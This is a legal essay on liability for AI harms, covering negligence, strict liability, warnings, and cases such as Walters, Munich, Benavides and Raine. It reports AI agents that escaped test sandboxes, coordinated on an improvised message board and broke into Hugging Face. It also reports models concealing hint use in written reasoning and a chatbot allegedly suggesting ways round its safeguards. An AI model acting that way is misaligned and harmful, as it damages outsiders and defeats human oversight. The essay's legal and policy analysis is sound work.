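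Ramakrishnan would narrow the gap with what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as an act that would be a crime for a person, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. Breaking into a cold store's control system would probably qualify. The owner would not have to find an expert willing to testify against the industry, but the developer could still win by persuading the jury it had been careful. He also wants courts to let people sue over some purely financial or emotional harms, for example when a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer.

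Ramakrishnan is more sympathetic to product liability, but thinks it can only supplement negligence. Because it requires a sale or distribution, it generally does not cover a model that a thief steals from a badly protected server or that an outside testing firm misuses. It also focuses juries on a product's design, but developers discover most of a model's behaviour through training and testing rather than designing it. Often it matters more whether they tested enough, or whether their staff watched how customers were using the model. Product liability also developed to protect consumers, and he worries that courts will give too little weight to outsiders such as the cold-store owner.

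Another proposal is vicarious liability, which would make developers liable for their models' wrongs as employers are for their employees'. But employers are usually liable only for what employees do as part of their job. An agent that defrauds a stranger while buying party supplies for a user is arguably not doing its job, and a model that a user has downloaded is no longer working for its developer.

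It would also be hard to decide when a model had been negligent. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it a bad database. The model may have behaved reasonably given its data, but that does not excuse the developer. Comparing a model's error rate with that of human professionals will not work for long either, since a medical model can hardly be worse than the average doctor if nearly all doctors rely on it. Ramakrishnan grants that vicarious liability would help victims of fraud, but he would rather change negligence law in the way he proposes.

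### Losses larger than the company

If a $1 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the damage reaches $5 trillion. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse under strict liability, because even a careful developer would lose everything. Under negligence, a careful developer might survive by showing that it took reasonable care.

He illustrates the point with a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows what each programme would cost under strict liability, assuming that victims always win.

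| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected loss | Society's cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Now suppose courts apply negligence and treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. A developer that adopts the advanced programme spends $50 million and owes nothing after an accident. The basic programme would cost it $60 million, so the developer upgrades.

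Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also encourage the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak. Even if courts required that programme, the developer would still find it cheaper to run the basic one and risk bankruptcy than to spend $200 million. Negligence therefore does better than strict liability here only if courts require a precaution the developer finds worth paying for. Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule gives developers enough reason to prevent the largest catastrophes, which is partly why he wants regulation. He also fears that a developer facing ruin after one accident would gamble on even riskier projects to save itself.

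Compulsory insurance is a more promising reply. Under Weil's version, a developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors set aside enough money. This could work even if insurers did not cover the whole loss. If they charged a fair price for cover under each safety programme in the table, the developer would choose the comprehensive one once it and its insurers together had to pay more than $37.5 billion of the $200 billion loss.

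That requires insurers to know which programme a developer really follows and how much it reduces the risk. Nobody can yet estimate such risks well, and Weil says that insurers will need better ways to evaluate models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI accident seen so far, but treats catastrophes as "another story". For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, the paper favours strict liability that is capped and falls only on the developer, similar to the Price–Anderson Act's arrangement for nuclear power. Weil objects to a cap because he wants developers to worry about the worst outcomes.

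Insurance requirements and strict liability are also hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm happens. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

### Proving the cause and dealing with other people's acts

Even under strict liability, the owner has to prove that this developer's model caused her loss. If the agent ran on the developer's servers, there should be logs. If the property company downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines, there may be no logs, and the developer could say that another model was responsible. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would therefore encourage developers to release models in forms that are hard to trace. Under negligence, a jury could hold that choice against them.

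Ramakrishnan also points out that judges often accept weaker proof of causation from victims who have strong proof of carelessness. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who was found to be missing more than five hours after he was last seen. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the shipowner pay. If victims no longer had to prove carelessness, judges might become stricter about causation, though Ramakrishnan calls this speculative.

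The developer could also argue that the property company was to blame because it gave the agent its instructions and its access to the building. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from either. The two companies can then argue with each other about who should bear it. This would protect the owner if the property company went bankrupt. It would not help the owner identify the model, and it would not help if neither company could pay.

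Crimes committed with a model's help are a harder case for this view. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay merely because its model had taught the thief. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI with the telephone and electricity networks. People who lose money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, although an electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire.

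The cold-store case is more like the fire, since nobody asked the agent to do any damage. The owner of a dangerous thing can also be liable when someone else's crime causes the harm. In the 1970s thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and set off a blast to hide the theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the store's operators strictly liable for the damage to nearby property. A court could extend that reasoning to a developer whose dangerous model was stolen, but it would be much harder to extend it to a developer whose model a criminal had used like any other customer.

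### Useful work that developers might abandon

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. For example, most people who ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine need the answer, but a few may use it to hurt themselves. A developer that has to pay for every injury will train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if answering was unreasonable. He thinks similar pressure has already driven some manufacturers out of the vaccine market.

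Weil replies that strict liability discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits, and that the government can subsidise research with wide public value. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change what the chatbot says about medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether the model answered or refused. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would help, and no legislature is likely to enact one.

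A narrower rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Legislators would then have to decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help surely would, but it is less clear whether the ability merely to find flaws in complicated software should, because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

The objection is strong for information and tools that people can misuse, but much weaker for agents that do damage nobody asked for. Ramakrishnan himself says that strict liability limited to egregious malfunctions would largely avoid the objection, although he prefers to get most of the same benefit through negligence. The public loses nothing useful if agents stop turning off strangers' refrigerators. But a developer that could not reliably prevent such shutoffs might stop its agents from controlling buildings,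 and its customers would lose the savings on their electricity bills.

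## Whether a warning to users moves the loss onto them

A developer could keep selling building-control agents and tell customers to supervise them closely. Under American law, that warning might defeat some claims by customers who received it. It would help much less against a claim that the developer should have built a safer agent, or a claim by someone who never received the warning.

### Warnings and safer designs

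An adequate warning defeats a claim for failure to warn, because the company did what the claimant says it failed to do. It can also support the defence of assumption of risk. A claimant who knew about a danger, understood it and chose to face it anyway may lose some or all of her compensation. Many states now treat such a choice as carelessness and reduce the award by the claimant's share of the blame.

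Claims about design work differently. In 1965 the American Law Institute let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and did not consider a product defective if it was safe for those who did. The institute changed its position in 1998, in comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Products Liability. If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place, because users may never see the warning, may not be paying attention or may have little reason to obey it. If there is no reasonable safer design, an adequate warning is normally enough.

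The comment illustrates this with a worker who loses his balance while jumping onto the back of a moving rubbish truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck carried a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't prevent an accidental slip.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied the same idea to a mechanic who had fitted a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, despite a label on the tyre warning that this could make it explode. The tyre exploded, and the court upheld an award against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence that a stronger tyre edge would have prevented the explosion. However, the Restatement does not bind state courts, and some still give warnings more weight than comment l does.

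The earlier invented example shows how effective a warning has to be. The fault causes an expected loss of $500,000 a year, and a fix costs $300,000. Suppose a free warning makes customers careful enough to prevent a fraction *r* of the accidents. The fix is still worth its cost if

(1 − r) × $500,000 > $300,000

which is true whenever *r* is below 0.4. If the warning prevents one accident in five, an expected loss of $400,000 remains and a reasonable developer would also make the fix. If it prevents half of them, only $250,000 remains and the warning is a sufficient precaution. A developer that runs its own model can often see from its logs whether customers change their behaviour after a warning.

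A notice that AI "can make mistakes" probably prevents very few accidents like the cold-store one, because it doesn't tell the property company what to do. An instruction to keep the agent off any network shared with other businesses would be far more useful.

### The new European rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how a company presented its product, so warnings can affect their decision. But under recital 31, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must still ask how much safety people are entitled to expect. Companies must also allow for some misuse, such as machine operators losing concentration and children behaving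 in foreseeable ways.

Recitals guide judges but, unlike a directive's articles, do not bind them. Article 15 is binding and stops a company from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract. A European consumer who clicked "accept" on a damages cap would therefore keep her claim under the Directive. The Directive protects only individuals and doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, so it would not cover the cold-store owner's stock. She would have to rely on her own country's negligence law.

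### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

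She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), ChatGPT had also told Riehl it could not open the link he gave it and that the lawsuit was too recent for it to know about. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

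OpenAI also won on two other grounds, which Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes as independent of that one. The first was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done to prevent such errors, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that its efforts were among the best in the industry. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would invent facts, but the judge replied that holding OpenAI liable for this would amount to strict liability. The second ground was that Walters could not recover damages, because he had admitted that the false statement did him no harm.

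OpenAI would therefore have won even if it had never issued a disclaimer. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the lawsuit "terrible" and thinks its lessons are limited. But he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in suing over AI hallucinations. Before the ruling, Walters's lawyers had made a similar objection, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who spreads a story while admitting that it may not be true (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

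A commentary published by the think tank AEI is more favourable, arguing that the decision encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The judge's reasoning about fault supports this, since OpenAI's work on reducing errors counted in its favour. Her reasoning about what Riehl could have believed gives companies much less incentive to reduce errors, because it would let a developer avoid liability through warnings alone, provided that readers took them seriously.

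Walters had not used ChatGPT to get the summary, and the warnings were not addressed to him. The warnings still defeated his claim, because a false statement damages a person's reputation only if somebody believes it. The cold-store owner's loss did not depend on what anyone believed, because the agent turned off her refrigerators and the stock would have warmed with or without a disclaimer.

The ruling may not help developers much in other defamation cases. Haynes Boone describes a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, over an AI-generated claim that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The company says customers saw the claim and cancelled their business. If it can prove this, it will have readers who believed the statement and a measurable loss, both of which Walters lacked.

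### The search summary in Munich

A German court was much less receptive to the idea that users know better than to trust AI. In January 2026, when people typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, it could suggest adding the German word for "scam". If they did, Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, answered yes. It described subscription traps and connected the publisher and a related company with unrelated businesses. None of the pages it linked to made that connection, and the first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention either company.

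The companies' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. More than three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for more information. The companies went to court, and on 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google had chosen to offer the system and was the only party that could influence its algorithms.

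Google argued at the hearing that users know they must not trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it through the links. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but said this does not normally relieve anyone of liability for a false statement. German courts already apply the same rule to newspaper headlines. If a headline makes a complete claim by itself, the publisher cannot defend it by pointing to a more accurate article inside. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page.

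They also noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Users had to click on three dots to open a box with further explanations. This leaves some doubt about how the court would have treated a prominent warning. Its reasoning about headlines suggests that a warning would not have been enough, but the lack of any hint in the overview was one of its reasons for thinking that users had no cause to check.

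The ruling is also limited because it is an interim order to stop, not an award of damages, and German law does not require a claimant to prove fault to get such an order. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). But other German courts have moved in a similar direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes related decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case may give Germany's Federal Court of Justice a chance to settle the question.

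Schneier supports the Munich result with an argument about incentives. A company is liable if a writer it employs publishes something false about a person. If a disclaimer always protected the company from liability for an AI's errors, the company could replace the writer with AI and save on both wages and damages, even if the AI made more mistakes.

### A driver who ignored his car

*Benavides v. Tesla* involved much simpler AI than a chatbot, but the jury had to consider far more specific warnings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her companion, Dillon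 Angulo.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) lists the warnings it had given. The owner's manual told drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee had to accept the system's limits on the touchscreen before he could turn on the steering function, and a reminder appeared each time he used it. In the 75 seconds before the crash, the car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones. He admitted that he had never read the manual and that he knew it was his job to pay attention.

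The victims replied that Tesla could have designed the system differently. Tesla's instructions told drivers not to use Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car let them turn it on there. If a driver ignored too many alerts, the system shut off, which Tesla called a "strikeout", but the driver could clear this by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. One of the victims' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

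In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the sums that the jury awarded before dividing them:

| | Full award | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
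| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

McGee had settled with the victims separately. Blaming the driver did help Tesla, because his share of the fault reduced the compensation it owed by about $86 million. But Tesla still owed its own share, and the punitive damages were more than twice what it had saved.

Tesla argues that under Florida law an inadequate warning cannot have caused an accident if the driver never read it. That is a good answer to the claim that the manual should have been clearer, but it also gives the victims a good argument about design, because a warning that a driver never reads does not prevent accidents. Tesla's better argument is that no design would have helped. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the company says no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. If the appeal court agrees, Tesla could win without a ruling that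 its warnings were adequate.

The verdict is weaker evidence about warnings than it may seem, because the jury heard claims about both the design and the warnings, and Tesla says there is no way to know which theory persuaded the jury. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside. Tesla then appealed to a federal appeals court. In July business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending.

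The appeal could reduce the punitive award even if Tesla remains liable. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Tesla wants the court to count only its share of the compensation, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the court counts the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the award would fit under it. Tesla also argues that the federal constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against any punitive damages because the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

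### Terms of use and a teenager

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the California lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI relied on a contract, its terms of use, as well as on warnings. In its November 2025 reply, it argued that the 16-year-old had misused ChatGPT. The terms required people under 18 to get a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Users also agreed not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

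These are OpenAI's defences, not a court's findings, and the contract argument has several weaknesses. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Products Liability, sellers of new products cannot use disclaimers or waivers to defeat an otherwise valid product claim for physical injury. That rule would help the family only if the court treats ChatGPT as a product. California courts enforce some waivers of negligence claims, but not for services the public needs or for gross negligence.

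OpenAI can also use the terms as evidence of misuse, without asking the court to enforce them as a contract. But misuse is a poor defence when the company should have expected it, and many teenagers use chatbots, some of them in distress. The family says that ChatGPT suggested how to get around its safeguards by telling Adam that it could discuss suicide for purposes such as fiction. If that is true, OpenAI is blaming him for doing what its product suggested.

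ChatGPT's repeated suggestions to seek help are better evidence for the company than the terms, because he actually saw the suggestions. Their value depends on what else ChatGPT told him in the same conversations. A jury could reasonably give the company little credit for a helpline number if the next answer helped him plan his death.

The family will also argue that OpenAI could have built a safer product, such as one that ended such conversations or alerted a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the family sued. In California, claimants in strict product liability cases can use a later safety improvement as evidence, so the family may be able to cite these controls to show that a safer design was practical. OpenAI could reply that the controls would not have saved him, since a teenager can open an account without telling his parents.

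### Why warnings worked in one case and not another

| Case | Harm | What the company told users | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | A false accusation that its only reader did not believe | Repeated disclaimers and warnings in the chat | OpenAI won, partly because of the warnings | Trial court ruling, May 2025 |
| Munich | False claims about two publishers | An "AI overview" label and links to sources | Google must stop making most of the claims | Interim order, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
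| *Benavides* | A death and a serious injury | Manual, on-screen reminders and alerts | Tesla 33% at fault | Appeal pending in July 2026 |
| *Raine* | A teenager's suicide | Terms of use and suggestions to seek help | No ruling on these defences in OpenAI's filing | Defences raised, November 2025 |

Differences between German and American law explain some of this, but differences in the facts explain more. Riehl could protect Walters completely by checking the accusation before he repeated it. Checking was easy for him because he was a journalist and knew how to do it, and ChatGPT had given him specific reasons to be suspicious. The people searching for the Munich publisher had less reason to check, and the publisher could not make them. It complained to Google, which was all it could do.

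McGee could have prevented the crash just as easily by looking at the road. But driver assistance tends to make people pay less attention, so a company that sells it should expect some drivers to ignore reminders. Tesla's system also recorded a strikeout each time McGee ignored too many reminders. After about 20 strikeouts, merely warning him again relies on a precaution that has already failed repeatedly.

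Vulnerability matters most in *Raine*. A warning gives a person information and leaves the decision to him. That makes sense for a journalist checking a story, but very little sense for a suicidal 16-year-old, whose judgement is itself at risk. Comment l makes a similar point about users who lack the motivation to follow a warning. In such cases a developer has to rely much more on what its model will and won't do.

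Developers can reasonably reply that a safer design isn't always available. Nobody knows how to build a language model that never states a falsehood, so a prominent warning may be the best precaution against some errors. That argument is harder to make when the safer design is a longer lockout or an agent with access to fewer systems. Even where no fix exists, a developer can limit where people use the product, and a warning is a weak defence for selling it for a job it can't do safely.

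### People who never saw the warning

The cold-store owner did not know about the developer's warning, so she cannot have assumed the risk. Terms of use, including procedural clauses and damages caps, generally bind only the people who agree to them. Haynes Boone mentions Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist. The court sent his case to private arbitration. A company usually needs the claimant's agreement to send a case to arbitration, and the cold-store owner never agreed.

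*Benavides* shows how large the difference can be. With the same car, warnings and alleged defects, if McGee had been the one injured and a jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have collected nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers.

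A warning to somebody else can still reduce what a bystander recovers. Suppose the cold-store owner loses $1 million of stock, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the property company because it ignored a clear instruction about network access. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes her $300,000. If the property company is bankrupt, she bears the other $700,000, although the jury assigned her no fault. In a state with joint and several liability, she could collect the full $1 million from the developer, which would then have to seek $700,000 from its bankrupt customer.

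So a warning must shift blame onto someone who saw it before it can shift a loss onto someone who didn't. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses have an obvious reason to write such warnings carefully.

### Passing the risk to deployers

Developers warn deployers mainly through technical documentation and through system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and limits. The EU's AI Act makes this partly compulsory by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do.

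A deployer that has this information can be negligent where it would otherwise not have been at fault. If the property company knew that the agent sometimes broke into other systems and still gave it unrestricted network access, the cold-store owner has a strong claim against the company. The developer may then argue that it reasonably relied on a professional customer to take precautions. American courts accept versions of this argument from suppliers of chemicals and prescription drugs, because the customer or prescribing doctor knows more about the final use than the manufacturer does.

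Courts do not automatically accept the defence that a supplier left its customer to pass on a warning. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that the supplier must have actually and reasonably relied on the customer to do so. An AI developer would have trouble showing this if it could see from its logs that many customers ignored the instruction. Passing the warning on would also have done little for the cold-store owner, because she could not have inspected or restricted another business's agent.

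The argument works best when the deployer controls the danger. A hospital decides which patients a diagnostic tool is for, and it can keep a doctor in charge. A property company using an AI agent has less control. It can restrict the agent's network access, but it cannot retrain the model and may be unable to test for behaviour that appears once in a thousand tasks. A footnote about this behaviour in a 200-page system card would not help the company much, and it would not show that the developer could not have removed the behaviour.

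Contracts between businesses shift losses more reliably than warnings do. A developer can cap what it owes a deployer, or require the deployer to reimburse it for claims by outsiders. Courts enforce many such clauses because both sides are companies that can negotiate, although a small deployer often has little chance to. The clauses only divide the cost between the two companies, so an injured outsider can still claim just as much from the developer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer will recover little of that money.

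Large customers can bargain for the developer to cover some of their losses. That would give the developer a reason to improve the model even if courts never ruled against the developer. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms, so much of the risk may end up with the companies least able to assess it or pay for it.

### What cigarette labels did

Cigarette companies got much stronger protection from warnings, but only because Congress wrote it into a statute. From 1966 every packet sold in the United States had to carry a caution that smoking might be hazardous. In 1969 Congress required stronger wording and prohibited states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes.

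Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's case against Liggett and other tobacco companies reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) that an award of damages can count as a state "requirement". The 1969 law therefore barred claims that, after it took effect, the companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising and promotion. It also barred the claim that their advertising had played down the official warning.

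The family could still sue over a failure to warn in earlier years, because the original labelling law did not block such claims. They could also sue over broken promises about the product, false statements of fact and a conspiracy to hide the dangers, and over careless testing and research if those claims did not depend on advertising or promotion. The Court did not consider any claim about the design of the cigarettes.

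Although some claims survived in principle, the family collected nothing. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a jury had found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966. But it put 80% of the fault on Mrs Cipollone, so under New Jersey law the family received nothing for the missing warnings. An appeals court threw out the $400,000 the jury had awarded her husband for broken promises in Liggett's advertising. The family could have had a new trial after the Supreme Court's ruling, but they gave up, largely because continuing would have cost too much.

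A compulsory warning does not move the loss onto users unless the statute also bars their claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. The federal drug regulator had approved the label, but the Supreme Court let her keep her award, partly because Congress had never barred such claims against drug makers and partly because the manufacturer could itself have strengthened the warning.

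The AI disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble the drug rules more than the cigarette rules, because they do not bar injury claims. If Congress standardised AI warnings using the language of the 1969 cigarette law, the cold-store owner might lose any claim that the developer should have warned more clearly. Her claim that the developer skipped a safety test would be much more likely to survive.

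## Whether opacity and autonomy excuse the developer

To prove that a skipped safety test caused the loss of her stock, the cold-store owner has to answer the developer's second argument, that nobody can explain why the agent turned off her refrigerators. This may well be true, because technical opacity affects everyone, including the engineers who trained the model. But the owner also faces organisational opacity, which affects only outsiders, because the developer has the test results, logs and messages she wants to see. A developer can honestly plead technical opacity while benefiting mostly from organisational opacity.

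### What researchers can explain

A large language model produces each word through billions of calculations, and nobody wrote the rules they follow. Interpretability researchers can find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, and can sometimes trace how the model combines them to reach a short answer. Anthropic's researchers traced one of the company's models this way in 2025 and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but even those explanations left out most of what the model was doing. Methods have improved since, but nobody can yet fully explain why an agent took a particular step in a task that lasted hours.

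Developers can also read the reasoning that recent models write out before they act, though this is a cruder source of information. It is not fully reliable. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions, and models that had used a hint usually did not mention it. But the written reasoning often shows well enough what an agent was trying to do.

Courts rarely need more than that. In many American states, someone bitten by a dog can win by showing that the owner knew it was dangerous, without explaining what was happening in the dog's brain. Similarly, the cold-store owner doesn't need to know which calculations led the agent to her refrigerators, but she does need to show that the developer had reason to expect this sort of behaviour and that an affordable precaution would have prevented it. Most of the evidence for both is in the developer's files.

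### Bathaee's argument

The best-known case for taking technical opacity seriously is Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Bathaee, a lawyer, argued that three ordinary legal tests fail when a system is so opaque that nobody can work out how it reached a decision, which information determined it, or even which factors mattered most.

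The first is intent. American law, for example, prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders on a financial market while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. A trading program told only to make money could learn to do this by itself. Its programmer never intended any fake orders, and courts do not treat a program as having intentions of its own.

The second is foreseeability. People use machine learning partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, so a developer can plausibly say that it did not expect the one that caused the harm. The third is causation. A claimant may prove that the developer used bad training data, but she also has to show that better data would have changed the decision that hurt her, which she may be unable to do if nobody can trace the decision.

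If courts applied all three tests strictly, a company could reduce its liability by using systems it understood less well. To avoid this, Bathaee proposed that courts relax the tests when a system is opaque or runs without supervision, and keep them when people can understand and supervise it. If a developer cites his account of the problem in its defense, the claimant will probably cite this proposal in response.

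The other reply, which Ramakrishnan made to Weil, is that releasing a system can itself be careless. A company that cannot predict what its agent will do has good reason to limit the agent's access, watch it closely or keep it off the market, so unpredictability becomes part of the case against the developer.

### Nine weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a good test of both positions because the record is unusually detailed. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with some safeguards turned off. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

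The table follows OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The "message board" was a channel that agents had improvised on an internal server meant to let them install software.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no shutdown |
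| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Leaders responsible for the response did not yet grasp the importance of the message board | Restarted the hacking tests |
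| 10–13 July | No alert led staff to the break-in at Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led responders to credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and informed the public |
| 23–29 July | Staff found one more copy of a related model still running | Shut down the models in stages |

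Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the break-in. The staff who responded on 27 June also knew about the message board, although the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what it meant. In an ordinary negligence case, this gap between staff and leaders would not help OpenAI much, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. It could help OpenAI avoid punitive damages in California, because the people who knew may have been too junior for their knowledge to count.

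OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a collective of agents attacking someone without authorisation, and a reasonable person in May might not have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of hacking another company. But OpenAI had already seen an agent go somewhere without permission.

Later defendants will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen a cyberattack by their AI. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo accepts that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but says proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". By then, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had broken into websites during tests.

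### Rogue agents or bad management

In a summary published with the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and called the incident a "warning shot" about agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this language. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". Their report for Princeton University's technology policy centre instead calls the incident a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. An investigator taking this approach would ask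 who allowed the tests to restart on 7 July before asking why an agent sought Hugging Face's data.

That is the better order for a lawsuit, because managers, unlike models, can testify. But Nguyen and colleagues overstate parts of the record. They describe the June alert as "overridden", although OpenAI's staff investigated it and then misjudged it. They also say there is no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents, but the agents had got past controls that OpenAI had tested, partly by finding flaws nobody knew about. A court could accept both that the agents were unusually hard to contain and that OpenAI had been careless in containing them.

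OpenAI admits in its account that it had not extended its usual safeguards to these tests and had handled early warnings badly, so the account doesn't read like a document written only to avoid blame. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. The summary, published the same day, says they "should have", and a claimant's lawyer would quote the summary. Neither document is evidence that OpenAI chose the word "misaligned" to protect itself, since its researchers have used the term for years.

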